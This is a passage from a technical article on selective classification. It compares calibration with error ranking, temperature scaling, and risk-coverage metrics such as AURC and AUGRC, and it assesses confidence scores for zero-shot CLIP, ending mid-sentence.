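The opposite case is a classifier whose confidence is wrong everywhere but still separates right answers from wrong ones. Galil and colleagues give an example with two models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay the same:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at full coverage | 95% | 40% |
| Confidence when right | 0.95 | 0.60 |
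| Confidence when wrong | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| ECE (percentage points) | 0 | 40 |
| Best selective accuracy | 95% | 100%, at 40% coverage |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence contains no information about which predictions are wrong. Model B is badly calibrated. It is underconfident at 0.60, where all its answers are right, and overconfident at 0.40, where they are all wrong. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.5, it makes no mistakes on the answers it gives.

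That doesn't make model B the better choice for everyone. Suppose an error has a penalty of 1 and an abstention has a penalty of $c$. Model A's average penalty is 0.05 if it always answers, and model B's is $0.6c$, so B's is lower only if the penalty for abstaining is less than a twelfth of the penalty for an error. B's user also needs to choose the right threshold. When the penalties favour B, Chow's rule sets the threshold above 0.91, so B would never answer. A few labelled examples would fix this by showing that B is right when its score is 0.60 and wrong when its score is 0.40. Labelled data couldn't provide a useful threshold for model A, because its scores are all equal.

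Anyone with labeled examples can correct miscalibration by mapping each score to the accuracy observed at that score, but correcting a bad ranking takes information that the score doesn't contain.

A good selective-accuracy curve is also no evidence of calibration, because the scores affect the curve only through how they rank the answers. Any strictly increasing change to the scores preserves that ranking and leaves the curve unchanged. If the third classifier in the first table halved all its scores, to 0.225 and 0.475, it would still reach 95% accuracy at 50% coverage, but its ECE would rise from 0 to 35 points.

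For the same reason, a calibration method that only applies an increasing function to the confidence score can't improve abstention at a given coverage. Rabanser and Papernot make this point about isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve from confidence to accuracy. Histogram binning can make abstention worse because it gives every image in a bin the same score, so the choice of which of them to abstain on becomes arbitrary. Rabanser and Papernot cite a 2024 study by Le-Coz and colleagues in which histogram binning and vector scaling consistently made the ranking worse, and they advise against using either for selective classification.

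Researchers sometimes use "calibration" for both properties. Ge, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models*, describe a well-calibrated confidence estimate as one that is low for incorrect predictions and high for correct ones. That describes good ranking, and model A would not meet the description despite being perfectly calibrated. Ge and colleagues also describe a fault in CLIP that could damage both properties. Of ImageNet's 1,000 class names, "fig" has the highest average similarity to the images, and they suspect this is because "fig" is a common abbreviation of "figure" in captions. A bias towards one class can put wrong "fig" answers above right answers for other classes, and a single temperature can't remove the bias because it rescales all the classes alike.

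### How a temperature can change the order

Temperature scaling looks like another order-preserving change, because it never changes the predicted class. But it can change which of two images has the higher confidence. Suppose there are eleven classes. On image 1, one rival class is 1 logit behind the top class and the others are too far behind to matter. On image 2, all ten rivals are 3 logits behind. For CLIP, a logit of 1 is a difference of 0.01 in cosine similarity. The top probabilities are

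$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1/T}}, \qquad p_2 = \frac{1}{1+10\,e^{-3/T}}.$$

| Temperature $T$ | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

A classifier that could classify only one of the two images would choose image 1 at $T=1$ and image 2 at $T=0.5$. Their confidence order switches at about $T=0.87$.

This can't happen with two classes, because the top probability then depends only on the gap between them, and a larger gap means higher confidence at any temperature. With more classes, the temperature controls how much the distant rivals count. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, show that at a low temperature the top probability is approximately

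$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_1-z_2)/T}},$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the two largest logits. The images are then ordered by the top class's lead over the runner-up alone. At a very high temperature, they are ordered by its average lead over all the classes.

When there are many classes, the low-ranked ones can together make up a large part of the softmax sum. Cattelan and Silva found that in EfficientNet-B3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, the classes ranked 100th or lower together had about twice the runner-up's weight. With a temperature tuned for abstention, the combined weight of those classes fell to 0.5% of the runner-up's.

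Researchers have not always taken this reordering into account. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) lists temperature scaling among the methods that preserve the order, with exceptions in practice only when the gaps to the runner-up are extremely small, but the gaps in the example above are not small. In a closely related analysis, Rabanser and Papernot accept that temperature scaling can reorder images but argue that the effect is inherently limited.

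### The dispute over whether calibrating helps

Only experiments can show whether the new order is better than the old one, and the first large studies reached different conclusions. They mostly report AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn right answer scores higher than a randomly drawn wrong one. The AUROC values below are percentages, where 50 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* that most calibration methods are useless or harmful for detecting errors. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with and without techniques known to improve calibration. These included mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, and label smoothing, which moves some of the target probability from the true class to the others. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10,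 mixup lowered the ECE from 4.14 to 2.97 but also lowered AUROC from 90.8 to 86.9. Label smoothing lowered AUROC to 81.9.

Their explanation is that these techniques lower confidence on right answers as well as wrong ones. Average confidence moves closer to average accuracy, so the ECE improves, but the confidence scores for right and wrong answers overlap more.

The harm varied, however. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well, cut the same ResNet's ECE to 1.60 and left its AUROC at 90.7. On CIFAR-100, the drops in AUROC were below 2.5 points for the ResNet and two other networks. All of these techniques change how the network is trained, so they produce a different classifier. We can therefore learn little from them about rescaling the scores of a finished model, which is what a CLIP user would do.

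Zhu and colleagues tested temperature scaling, which is applied after training. A temperature fitted on validation images made error detection slightly worse, and the best temperature for the test images themselves improved it only negligibly. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) again found that popular calibration methods often harmed error detection, including on ImageNet. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) replied to Zhu and colleagues that calibration can help in certain tasks if the technique is suitable.

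Galil and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about temperature scaling, finding that it usually improved both AUROC and calibration across 523 ImageNet classifiers. But AUROC tended to rise only in models with a fitted temperature $T$ below 1, and tended to fall in those with a $T$ above 1.

This probably explains much of the disagreement. A $T$ above 1, which corrects overconfidence, gives more weight to classes that score far below the top one. Zhu and colleagues describe modern networks as generally overconfident, so the temperatures they fitted were probably above 1. Galil and colleagues also found a loss at temperatures above 1. Many of the ImageNet classifiers must have needed a $T$ below 1, which gives those low-scoring classes less weight.

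In Galil and colleagues' data, the two properties are also only loosely related across models. Over all 523 classifiers, a higher AUROC tended to go with a lower ECE (rank correlation −0.44). The correlation was −0.74 among the 33 ResNets but +0.76 among 28 XCiT models. The XCiT models that ranked their errors better therefore tended to be worse calibrated, and choosing among them by ECE would tend to favor a model less suited to abstaining.

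Cattelan and Silva separated the two aims directly. They took 84 ImageNet classifiers and fitted the temperature in two ways, once for calibration and once for the lowest average selective risk over all levels of coverage. They also tried a score that dispenses with the softmax. It subtracts the average logit from each logit, divides by an overall measure of the logits' size (the $p$-norm, with $p$ chosen on labelled images), and takes the largest result. The table gives AUROC for the classifier with the worst ranking in Galil and colleagues' study and for an older, less accurate one:

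| Confidence score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 77.3 | 86.6 |
| Same, $T$ fitted for calibration | 81.1 | 86.5 |
| Same, $T$ fitted for abstention | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| Largest normalised logit | 87.4 | 85.5 |

For EfficientNet-V2-XL, calibrating the confidence gave less than half the improvement that a different temperature could. With the original score, no threshold could bring the model's error rate below 5%. With the normalised logit, it reached a 2% error rate while answering 55% of the images. VGG16 had nothing to gain, and the normalised logit made it slightly worse, so Cattelan and Silva recommend keeping the original score wherever the new one doesn't help. Of the 84 classifiers, 58 improved noticeably.

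The results pointed to underconfidence, rather than the expected overconfidence, as the cause of poor ranking. The best temperature for abstention was generally below 1. The temperature fitted for calibration gave the best calibration but only small gains in ranking. Among the methods that still produce probabilities, the one that improved ranking most did not significantly improve calibration and sometimes harmed it. This is the clearest evidence that calibration and ranking need different adjustments, even to the same scores.

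Rabanser and Papernot found the same in 2025 when they tested a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of all three but left selective accuracy largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks helped the most, because it changes the order of the images instead of only rescaling their scores.

### What temperature scaling does to CLIP's ranking

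All of those classifiers learned from labelled images of the task. *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) tests zero-shot CLIP. It reports the AUROC of CLIP's maximum softmax probability on 13 datasets, with and without temperature scaling, using the ViT-B/32 encoder. The table shows the eleven standard datasets, ordered by the ECEs that Jiang and colleagues measured with the ViT-B/16 encoder. Because the encoders differ, the ECE column is only roughly comparable with the others.

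| Dataset | ECE (Jiang and colleagues) | AUROC (Lafon and colleagues) | AUROC after temperature scaling (Lafon and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.96 | 80.8 | 80.7 |
| Food101 | 2.15 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| SUN397 | 2.19 | 78.8 | 79.0 |
| Flowers102 | 2.82 | 86.6 | 86.9 |
| UCF101 | 3.06 | 84.1 | 84.5 |
| OxfordPets | 4.45 | 87.2 | 89.1 |
| StanfordCars | 4.45 | 81.4 | 81.6 |
| Caltech101 | 5.07 | 88.1 | 90.4 |
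| Aircraft | 5.42 | 75.7 | 74.9 |
| EuroSAT | 7.22 | 64.1 | 63.0 |
| DTD | 8.23 | 77.4 | 76.9 |

The three datasets with the highest ECE also have the lowest AUROC. CLIP is least accurate on these three, so their difficulty may well explain both results. Among the other eight, a low ECE is weak evidence of good ranking. Caltech101 has the highest ECE of the eight and the best AUROC, while ImageNet has the lowest ECE and the second-lowest AUROC.

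Temperature scaling raised the average over all 13 datasets only from 81.8 to 82.0. It helped on eight datasets, made no difference on CIFAR-10 and hurt on four. The largest gains were on Caltech101 (2.3 points) and OxfordPets (1.9), and the largest losses were on EuroSAT (1.1) and Aircraft (0.8). This fits the pattern Galil and colleagues found, if the fitted $T$ was below 1 where CLIP gained and above 1 where it lost. CLIP is underconfident on Caltech101, at least. By the same pattern, calibrating the overconfident LAION models might make their ranking slightly worse.

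Lafon and colleagues also tested, in effect, for leftover ranking error by training a small network on labelled images to predict from CLIP's image and text vectors when CLIP would be wrong. On ImageNet the network reached an AUROC of 89.5, almost 9 points above CLIP's own confidence. ImageNet has the lowest ECE in the table, so even where CLIP is best calibrated, its vectors contain a good deal of information about its errors that its confidence does not reflect.

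## Risk-coverage curves and the numbers drawn from them

AUROC puts a classifier's ranking ability into one number. A user who has to decide how many images to hand over to a person needs more detail, namely the error rate at each level of coverage. The risk-coverage curve supplies it. Drawing one takes a set of labelled test images:

1. Classify every image and note the confidence of each answer.
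2. Sort the answers from the most to the least confident.
3. Go down the list, accepting one more answer at a time.
4. After each step, divide the errors so far by the number of answers accepted, and plot this selective risk against coverage.

Suppose a classifier labels ten images. From most to least confident, its answers are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, right, wrong, right and wrong.

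| Coverage | Newest answer | Errors so far | Selective risk | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | right | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 20% | right | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 30% | right | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 40% | wrong | 1 | 0.250 | 75% |
| 50% | right | 1 | 0.200 | 80% |
| 60% | right | 1 | 0.167 | 83% |
| 70% | right | 1 | 0.143 | 86% |
| 80% | wrong | 2 | 0.250 | 75% |
| 90% | right | 2 | 0.222 | 78% |
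| 100% | wrong | 3 | 0.300 | 70% |

Selective accuracy falls from 86% at 70% coverage to 75% at 40%, so a stricter threshold can make the remaining answers less accurate. Here, the stricter threshold discards three correct answers and keeps the error ranked fourth by confidence. With exactly calibrated scores, this couldn't happen over a whole population of images, but it easily happens by chance in a small sample.

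Curves from larger test sets are usually smoother. In *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) plotted a curve for a network trained on CIFAR-100, using 10,000 test images and the maximum softmax probability as the confidence score. Selective risk rose steadily from about 6% at half coverage to about 29% at full coverage.

### Six ways to summarise a curve

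Researchers who compare many scores or models usually reduce each curve to a number. The choice of number matters because each one answers a different question:

| Summary | Question it answers | Value for the ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| AURC | What is the selective risk, averaged over all coverages? | 0.153 |
| Excess AURC | How much of that would a perfect ordering of the same answers remove? | 0.088 |
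| AUROC | How often does a right answer score above a wrong one? | 0.762 |
| Accuracy at fixed coverage | If the classifier must answer 70% of the images, how many of those answers are right? | 86% |
| Coverage at required accuracy | If 85% of the answers must be right, how many images can it answer? | 70% |
| AUGRC | How many of all the images get a wrong answer, averaged over all coverages? | 0.110 |

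AURC is the average of the "selective risk" column. If $e_k$ is the number of errors among the $k$ most confident of $n$ answers,

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{e_k}{k}.$$

A perfect ordering would put the seven right answers first. Selective risk would then be zero up to 70% coverage and rise to 1/8, 2/9 and 3/10 in the last three steps, for an AURC of 0.065. This is the lowest AURC possible for this set of answers. Geifman and colleagues subtracted this minimum from the AURC and called the rest the excess AURC. In their CIFAR-100 example the minimum was 0.048 and the excess about 0.051, so roughly half of the AURC came from the classifier's errors and half from the way its confidence ordered its answers.

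AUROC compares each of the seven right answers with each of the three wrong ones, which gives 21 pairs. Three right answers score above the first error, six above the second and seven above the third, so the right answer scores higher in 16 pairs and the AUROC is 16/21, or about 0.76.

Two of the summaries describe a single point on the curve. Coverage at a required accuracy fits the bounded-improvement model, and accuracy at fixed coverage fits what *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) calls the bounded-abstention model, which sets a minimum coverage and minimises risk. These summaries are the easiest to act on, but they can change sharply when the requirement changes slightly. In the example, raising the required accuracy from 85% to 90% reduces coverage from 70% to 30%.

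Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) introduced AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. Generalised risk is the number of accepted errors divided by the number of all images, including those on which the classifier abstains, so the formula has $n$ where AURC has $k$. In the example, generalised risk is 0 for the first three steps, 0.1 for the next four, 0.2 for the next two and 0.3 for the last, so AUGRC is their average, 0.11.

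### How much a confident error should count

Traub and colleagues proposed AUGRC because they think AURC gives far too much weight to confident errors. An error raises the selective risk at its own position and every later one, and the increase is largest at early positions, where the denominator is small. In the example, the error in fourth place contributes 0.110 to the AURC of 0.153, while the errors in eighth and tenth place contribute 0.034 and 0.010. The same errors contribute 0.07, 0.03 and 0.01 to AUGRC, where an error's contribution falls by 0.01 with each later position.

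Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, worked out the weights for the whole population of images. They showed that AURC is the ordinary error rate with each error multiplied by $-\ln c$, where $c$ is the coverage at which the classifier starts to answer that image. The table compares these weights with those of AUGRC, after scaling both so that the average over all positions is 1:

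| Coverage at which the error enters | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.61 | 1.98 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.20 |

In AURC, the weight of an error on the most confident prediction grows without limit as the test set gets larger. With 10,000 images, that error counts almost ten times as much as one at an average position in the confidence ranking. AUGRC never gives an error more than twice the average weight.

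Traub and colleagues accept that selective risk is the right quantity at one chosen threshold. A patient whose scan the system has accepted wants to know how often accepted answers are wrong. But they argue that it shouldn't be averaged over thresholds, because a benchmark should measure the risk for any image before anyone knows whether the system will accept it. They also require that a summary improve whenever accuracy or ranking improves and the other stays the same. AURC fails this test. Suppose a second score reorders the ten answers so that the errors are in sixth, seventh and eighth place:

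| | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the errors | 4, 8, 10 | 6, 7, 8 |
| AUROC | 16/21 | 15/21 |
| AUGRC | 0.110 | 0.120 |
| AURC | 0.153 | 0.146 |

Accuracy is the same for both scores, and the second has a slightly worse AUROC, but its AURC is better because its five highest-ranked predictions are all correct.

On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues compared a score from Deep Gamblers, a method that trains a network to abstain on doubtful images, with the entropy of predictions averaged over random variations of a network. Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and a better AUROC, but the entropy score had the better AURC. The cause was a handful of confident errors by the Deep Gamblers network, which made only four of its 446 errors within the first 27% of coverage. The images behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC can also magnify mistakes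 in the test set.

They then re-ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six. On CIFAR-10, for example, the Deep Gamblers score rose from eighth place to third. To check that these changes weren't due to chance, they repeated the ranking on 500 random resamples of each test set, and both measures gave stable rankings. But the maximum softmax probability, CLIP's usual score, moved by at most two places on any dataset, so conclusions about it may depend less on the choice of measure than the changes in the top three suggest.

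*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) considers AUGRC but keeps excess AURC as its main summary, because it aims to expose confident errors at low coverage and AUGRC gives these less weight. The two measures ranked the paper's methods similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

Neither weighting seems right for every user, since both averages include coverages at which nobody would run the system. Galil and colleagues suggest averaging the selective risk only over the range the user cares about, if it is known. Between 70% and 90% coverage, the first score has an average risk of 0.21 and the second 0.33. At 40% and 50% coverage, the second makes no errors and the first has an average risk of 0.23. The choice between them is clear for a user with a coverage in mind, but the two full-range averages obscure it.

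All six summaries also treat every error as equally bad, so mistaking a lynx for a tabby cat counts the same as mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one. *UtilityBench* (2026), which concerns language models, proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage even if their errors differ in severity. The proof applies to any summary computed only from the sequence of right and wrong answers.

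### Why AURC mixes accuracy with ranking

A constant score contains no information about errors, and its AURC equals the classifier's error rate. With the accuracies that Liang and colleagues reported for zero-shot CLIP, such a score would have an AURC of 0.12 on OxfordPets. On Aircraft, where CLIP is right less than a quarter of the time, even a perfect ordering would have an AURC of 0.42. Because lower AURC is better, AURC alone would rank the constant score on OxfordPets well ahead of the perfect ordering on Aircraft.

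Excess AURC removes only part of the effect of accuracy, although it was meant to allow comparisons across problems. Galil and colleagues compare two classifiers that give every answer the same confidence, one with 20% accuracy and the other with 80%. Neither can rank its answers, but their excess AURCs are 0.32 and 0.18. For a constant score and accuracy $a$, excess AURC is approximately $-a\ln a$, which is largest at an accuracy of about 37%. It therefore penalises a middling classifier more than a very good or very bad one with the same useless score.

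For AUGRC, Traub and colleagues give an exact formula for how the two ingredients combine:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

The first term is the amount that ranking errors add, and the second is what remains with a perfect ordering. AUGRC is the probability that the classifier will answer a random image incorrectly when the threshold is set at the score of another randomly chosen image. For the ten answers, the formula gives 0.095 instead of 0.11 because it uses a smooth curve rather than ten steps. The difference vanishes as the test set grows.

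Under this formula, higher accuracy alone can lower AUGRC. If prompt ensembling raises accuracy from 65% to 68.5% and AUROC stays at 0.80, AUGRC falls from 0.107 to 0.093, although the confidence score is no better at detecting errors. Without any gain in accuracy, AUROC would have to rise to 0.86 to achieve the same reduction. A paper that reports only AURC or AUGRC for two prompts or two CLIP models therefore doesn't show whether the better result comes from better error detection or only from higher accuracy.

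Some researchers see the mixture as an advantage. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) recommends AURC as the main measure because some confidence scores require changes to training that also alter the classifier's accuracy. A score may detect errors well even though its training method caused many of them, so someone choosing a complete system to deploy should take both effects into account. But the mixture is unhelpful for studying whether calibration improves abstention, unless accuracy is held fixed, as it is when only the temperature changes. Sarkar and colleagues use AURC to summarise abstention with CLIP-based scores. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) reports accuracy, AUROC and AURC side by side for SigLIP, which lets readers separate the two effects.

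AUROC has the opposite weakness, since it ignores how often the classifier is right. Ding and colleagues objected in 2019 that it can therefore favour a less accurate classifier. If the least confident right answer among the ten, in ninth place, became an error, accuracy would fall from 70% to 60% and selective accuracy wouldn't improve at any coverage, but AUROC would rise from 0.76 to 0.88. Galil and colleagues reply that the change is artificial, since a real model that gave a different answer would also give a different confidence. Across their 523 ImageNet classifiers, the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was only 0.03, so AUROC did not systematically favour the less accurate ones.

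The nine zero-shot CLIP models that Galil and colleagues tested on ImageNet fell in exactly the same order by accuracy as by AUROC, a rank correlation of 1.0. The more accurate models tended to be worse calibrated, with a rank correlation of −0.63 between accuracy and good calibration. Choosing the model with the lowest ECE would therefore tend to select one with lower accuracy and lower AUROC. Nine models on one dataset are a small sample, but Lafon and colleagues also found that the AUROC of CLIP's confidence closely followed its accuracy from one dataset to another.

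### Curves that cross

A classifier whose curve lies below another's at every coverage is the better choice for anyone who cares only about error rates. When the curves cross, the better choice depends on the coverage. Galil and colleagues show this with two ImageNet classifiers, EfficientNet-V2-XL and the vision transformer ViT-B/32-SAM. EfficientNet-V2-XL has the higher overall accuracy and the better AURC, but it does not reach 95% selective accuracy at any coverage. ViT-B/32-SAM exceeds 95% at all coverages below 50%.

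EfficientNet-V2-XL is the better model for someone who must answer every image, but with its ordinary confidence score it is unusable for someone who needs 95% accuracy and can leave half of the images to a person. Coverage at a required accuracy shows this directly, while accuracy and AURC do not. Cattelan and Silva showed with their normalised logit that the problem is mostly the confidence score.

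The best classifiers in the study, none of which is zero-shot, offer a much better trade-off. One vision transformer reached 99% selective accuracy at 47% coverage and 95% at 80% coverage. Only vision transformers could classify more than 30% of the images at a required accuracy of 99%.

### Tied scores

The steps for drawing the curve assume that no two images have the same confidence. A threshold accepts or rejects tied images together, so their order shouldn't affect the result. *A Call to Reflect* found that a widely used implementation of AURC treated tied images as separate steps, in whatever order they appeared.

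The order of tied answers can change AURC a great deal when the tie is at the top of the list. Suppose the four most confident of the ten answers all have a confidence of exactly 1, and one of them is wrong. AURC is 0.153, as before, if the error comes last among the four, but 0.337 if it comes first, even though the classifier and the scores are the same. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of risk control in image classification, avoids the problem by using the expected risk under a random order within each tie. Selective risk is then 0.25 at each of the first four steps, and AURC is 0.228.

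Rounding can cause ties at 1. With 16-bit numbers, which are common in fast inference, every probability above about 0.9998 becomes exactly 1. CLIP's low temperature makes such probabilities more likely. Computing the softmax at higher precision separates most of them.

The curve also needs a convention below the lowest coverage that a threshold can reach. In the tied example, no threshold gives a coverage between 0 and 40%. *A Call to Reflect* describes another implementation that set the risk to zero below the lowest measured coverage, which rewarded scores with many ties at the top. Its own version keeps the risk measured at that point all the way down to zero coverage. It also joins the points with straight lines instead of averaging the steps, as does *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of abstention in scientific reasoning. For the ten untied answers, this gives an AURC of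 0.138 instead of 0.153. The difference is negligible with thousands of images, but it may fully explain small differences between papers. Some papers also multiply these areas by 1,000.

### Noise at low coverage

Error rates are lowest at the left end of the curve, but the estimates there are also the least certain. On a test set of 1,000 images, 10% coverage means 100 answers. If 95 of them are right, the 95% confidence interval for selective accuracy runs from about 89% to 98%. At 90% coverage, the interval for the same observed accuracy would be about 93% to 96%.

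These intervals use the Clopper-Pearson method, which works from exact binomial probabilities and gives a sensible answer even when there are no errors. If all 100 answers are right, the true error rate could still be as high as 3.6%. To be 95% sure that the error rate is below 1%, a user needs at least 299 answers, all correct. The 99% accuracy that Galil and colleagues report comes from a large enough sample to avoid this problem, about 23,500 answers, or 47% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

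A risk-coverage curve from a small study can show a clear improvement but leave the size of the remaining error rate uncertain. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about videos. Requiring higher confidence cut the error rate from 23.6% to 9.4%, at 63.7% coverage. The lower rate is based on 18 errors in 191 answers, so its confidence interval runs from roughly 6% to 14%, or from about one error in 16 answers to one in seven.

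One way to draw a confidence band around a curve is the bootstrap:

1. Draw a new test set of the same size from the old one, with replacement.
2. Redraw the curve.
3. Repeat this several hundred times.
4. At each coverage, keep the middle 95% of the risks.

Two scores should be compared on the same resampled images, using the difference between their results, because both will give low confidence to many of the same images. The bootstrap is unreliable where the sample has few or no errors. If the few hundred most confident answers are all correct, nearly every resampled curve will also start at zero risk, and the band will understate the uncertainty there.

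Both methods give a band that is valid at one coverage at a time. Someone who picks the best-looking point on the whole curve will tend to pick one that looks good partly by chance. *SIFT* (2026), a method for checking whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful, shows how to correct for this. If there are 20 candidate thresholds and the overall chance of failure should be at most 5%, each threshold gets a bound that fails at most 0.25% of the time. All 20 bounds then hold together with a probability of at least 95%. This correction widens the band, especially at low coverage.

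AURC has some of this noise because it gives the most weight to the part of the curve with the fewest answers. Zhou and colleagues show that the usual estimate of AURC is biased in finite samples, though it converges to the population value as the test set grows.

### The missing threshold

Even a precise curve can be drawn only after someone has checked every answer. The example shows 86% accuracy at 70% coverage, but a user has to choose a confidence threshold before seeing the labels. The curve doesn't show which threshold to use, because its axes are only coverage and risk.

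A user can set a threshold for coverage without labelled images. To answer 70% of the images, they can collect an unlabelled batch and set the threshold so that 30% of its scores fall below it. This works with CLIP as with any other classifier, as long as later images resemble the batch. Estimating how accurate the answers will be is harder, because a user without labelled images has to rely on the confidence values themselves.

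## Which confidence score separates CLIP's right answers from its wrong ones

The maximum softmax probability is only one of several confidence scores available for CLIP. They differ in what they measure and in what the user has to supply:

| Score | What it measures | What it needs besides CLIP and the class names |
|---|---|---|
| Raw similarity | cosine similarity between the image and the top class | nothing |
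| Maximum softmax probability | the top class's probability after comparison with its rivals | nothing |
| Margin | the top class's lead over the runner-up | nothing |
| Entropy | how widely the probability is spread over the classes | nothing |
| Agreement | how often the answer survives a new prompt or a small change to the image | several prompts, and an extra run of the image encoder for each changed image |
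| Memory retrieval | how well the class name matches the captions of similar images | a large collection of captioned images |
| Image prototypes | how closely the image resembles known examples of the predicted class | a few labelled images per class |
| Trained error predictor | the probability of an error, as estimated by a second network | labelled images to train it on |

All AUROC values below are percentages.

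### Why raw similarity is a poor score

CLIP picks the class with the highest similarity, so that similarity looks like a natural measure of confidence. But picking a class compares several names for one image, while a threshold compares different images. As a rough model, the similarity between image $x$ and class $k$ has three parts:

$$s_k(x) = a(x) + b_k + m_k(x).$$

Here $a(x)$ is an amount that the image adds to its similarity with every class name, $b_k$ is an amount that the class name adds for every image, and $m_k(x)$ is how well the two match. Within one image, $a(x)$ is the same for all the classes and can't affect the answer. Between images it varies, so a high similarity may reflect the kind of picture rather than a good match. Here are two invented examples:

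| | Top class | Runner-up | Third class | Softmax probability of the top class at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| Image B | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.997 |

Raw similarity ranks image A higher, even though A's top two classes are nearly tied. The softmax ranks image B higher because it depends only on the gaps between similarities, so $a(x)$ cancels out.

The class part $b_k$ does not cancel, so a bias such as CLIP's towards "fig" remains after the softmax. Normalising over the candidate classes therefore makes scores comparable across images but only partly corrects for differences between classes.

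Sarkar and colleagues measured CLIP's similarity between each image in UCF101, a dataset of human actions, and the name of its correct class. They found that the similarity varied widely within some classes and much less within others. They conclude that these similarities work for relative judgements, such as choosing a class, but not for the absolute judgement that a threshold requires.

The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability shows what the normalisation adds:

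$$\log p_{\max} = \frac{s_{\max}}{\tau} - \log\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(s_j/\tau).$$

The first term is the raw similarity, and the second is a penalty that grows when rivals come close. Another score, called energy, uses the sum in the second term as a measure of confidence, so close rivals raise it. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* compares these scores on the same answers from zero-shot CLIP with the ViT-B/16 encoder. The averages cover the ten standard datasets other than ImageNet:

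| Score | Effect of close rivals | AUROC, ten datasets | AUROC, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | raise the score | 59.4 | 61.6 |
| Raw similarity | none | 65.0 | 66.0 |
| Entropy (negated) | lower the score | 80.4 | 78.3 |
| DOCTOR | lower the score | 81.8 | 80.5 |
| Maximum softmax probability | lower the score | 82.2 | 81.0 |

Softmax probability, which normalises similarity over all the candidate classes, separates CLIP's right answers from its wrong ones better than raw similarity does, by 17 points on average and with no extra compute. On Caltech101, raw similarity scores 52.4, barely better than chance, while softmax probability scores 87.0.

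Entropy and DOCTOR, which is based on the sum of the squared class probabilities, also depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. If the top class has a probability of 0.6, the entropy is 0.67 when one other class has the remaining 0.4, but 1.59 when ten classes share it equally. The predicted chance of an error is 0.4 in both cases, which may be why entropy does slightly worse. Lafon and colleagues found the same order with the smaller ViT-B/32 encoder on 13 datasets, where entropy averaged 1.6 points less than the softmax probability and DOCTOR 0.2 points less.

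The margin probably performs about as well as the softmax probability. At a low temperature the two rank images almost identically, and Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, measured 87.4 for the margin and 87.6 for the softmax probability on trained classifiers. There is little reason to replace the softmax probability with another score that every classification already provides.

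Changing the model can matter more than choosing among these scores. On ImageNet, Lafon and colleagues report that softmax probability has an AUROC of 82.9 with a large CLIP model (ViT-L/14) and 86.8 with a SigLIP model of similar size.

### Agreement across prompts and image flips

In 2022, Ge and colleagues proposed a score that uses CLIP's sensitivity to wording. If the answer changes when the prompt changes, it is probably unreliable. In its graded form, the score is the share of prompts that give the same answer as the bare class names. They also used a yes-or-no version, which avoids having to choose a threshold:

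1. Classify the image with the bare class names, with the first 40 of the CLIP paper's 80 ImageNet prompts, with the last 40, and with all 80.
2. Classify the image again after swapping left and right.
3. Flag the image if any of these answers differ.

With the ViT-B/16 encoder, CLIP classified 21.58% of the flagged ImageNet images correctly, compared with 64.18% of all ImageNet images. The agreement score had an AUROC above 80, compared with about 70 for CLIP's highest similarity. Agreement also gave higher selective accuracy at every abstention rate. The results were similar for LiT, a model that pairs a fixed image encoder with a newly trained text encoder.

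Ge and colleagues then tried to correct the flagged answers instead of withholding them. They took the names of the five classes CLIP ranked highest and added broader and narrower terms from WordNet, a dictionary of related concepts. For example, CLIP had mistaken most hot-air balloons for airships because the class was called only "balloon". The new names raised accuracy by 17.13 points on the flagged images and by 3.60 points overall.

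Those two gains also imply how many images were flagged, because the other images kept their answers. The flagged share must be about 3.60/17.13, or 21%. If the classifier abstained on these images, its accuracy on the rest would be

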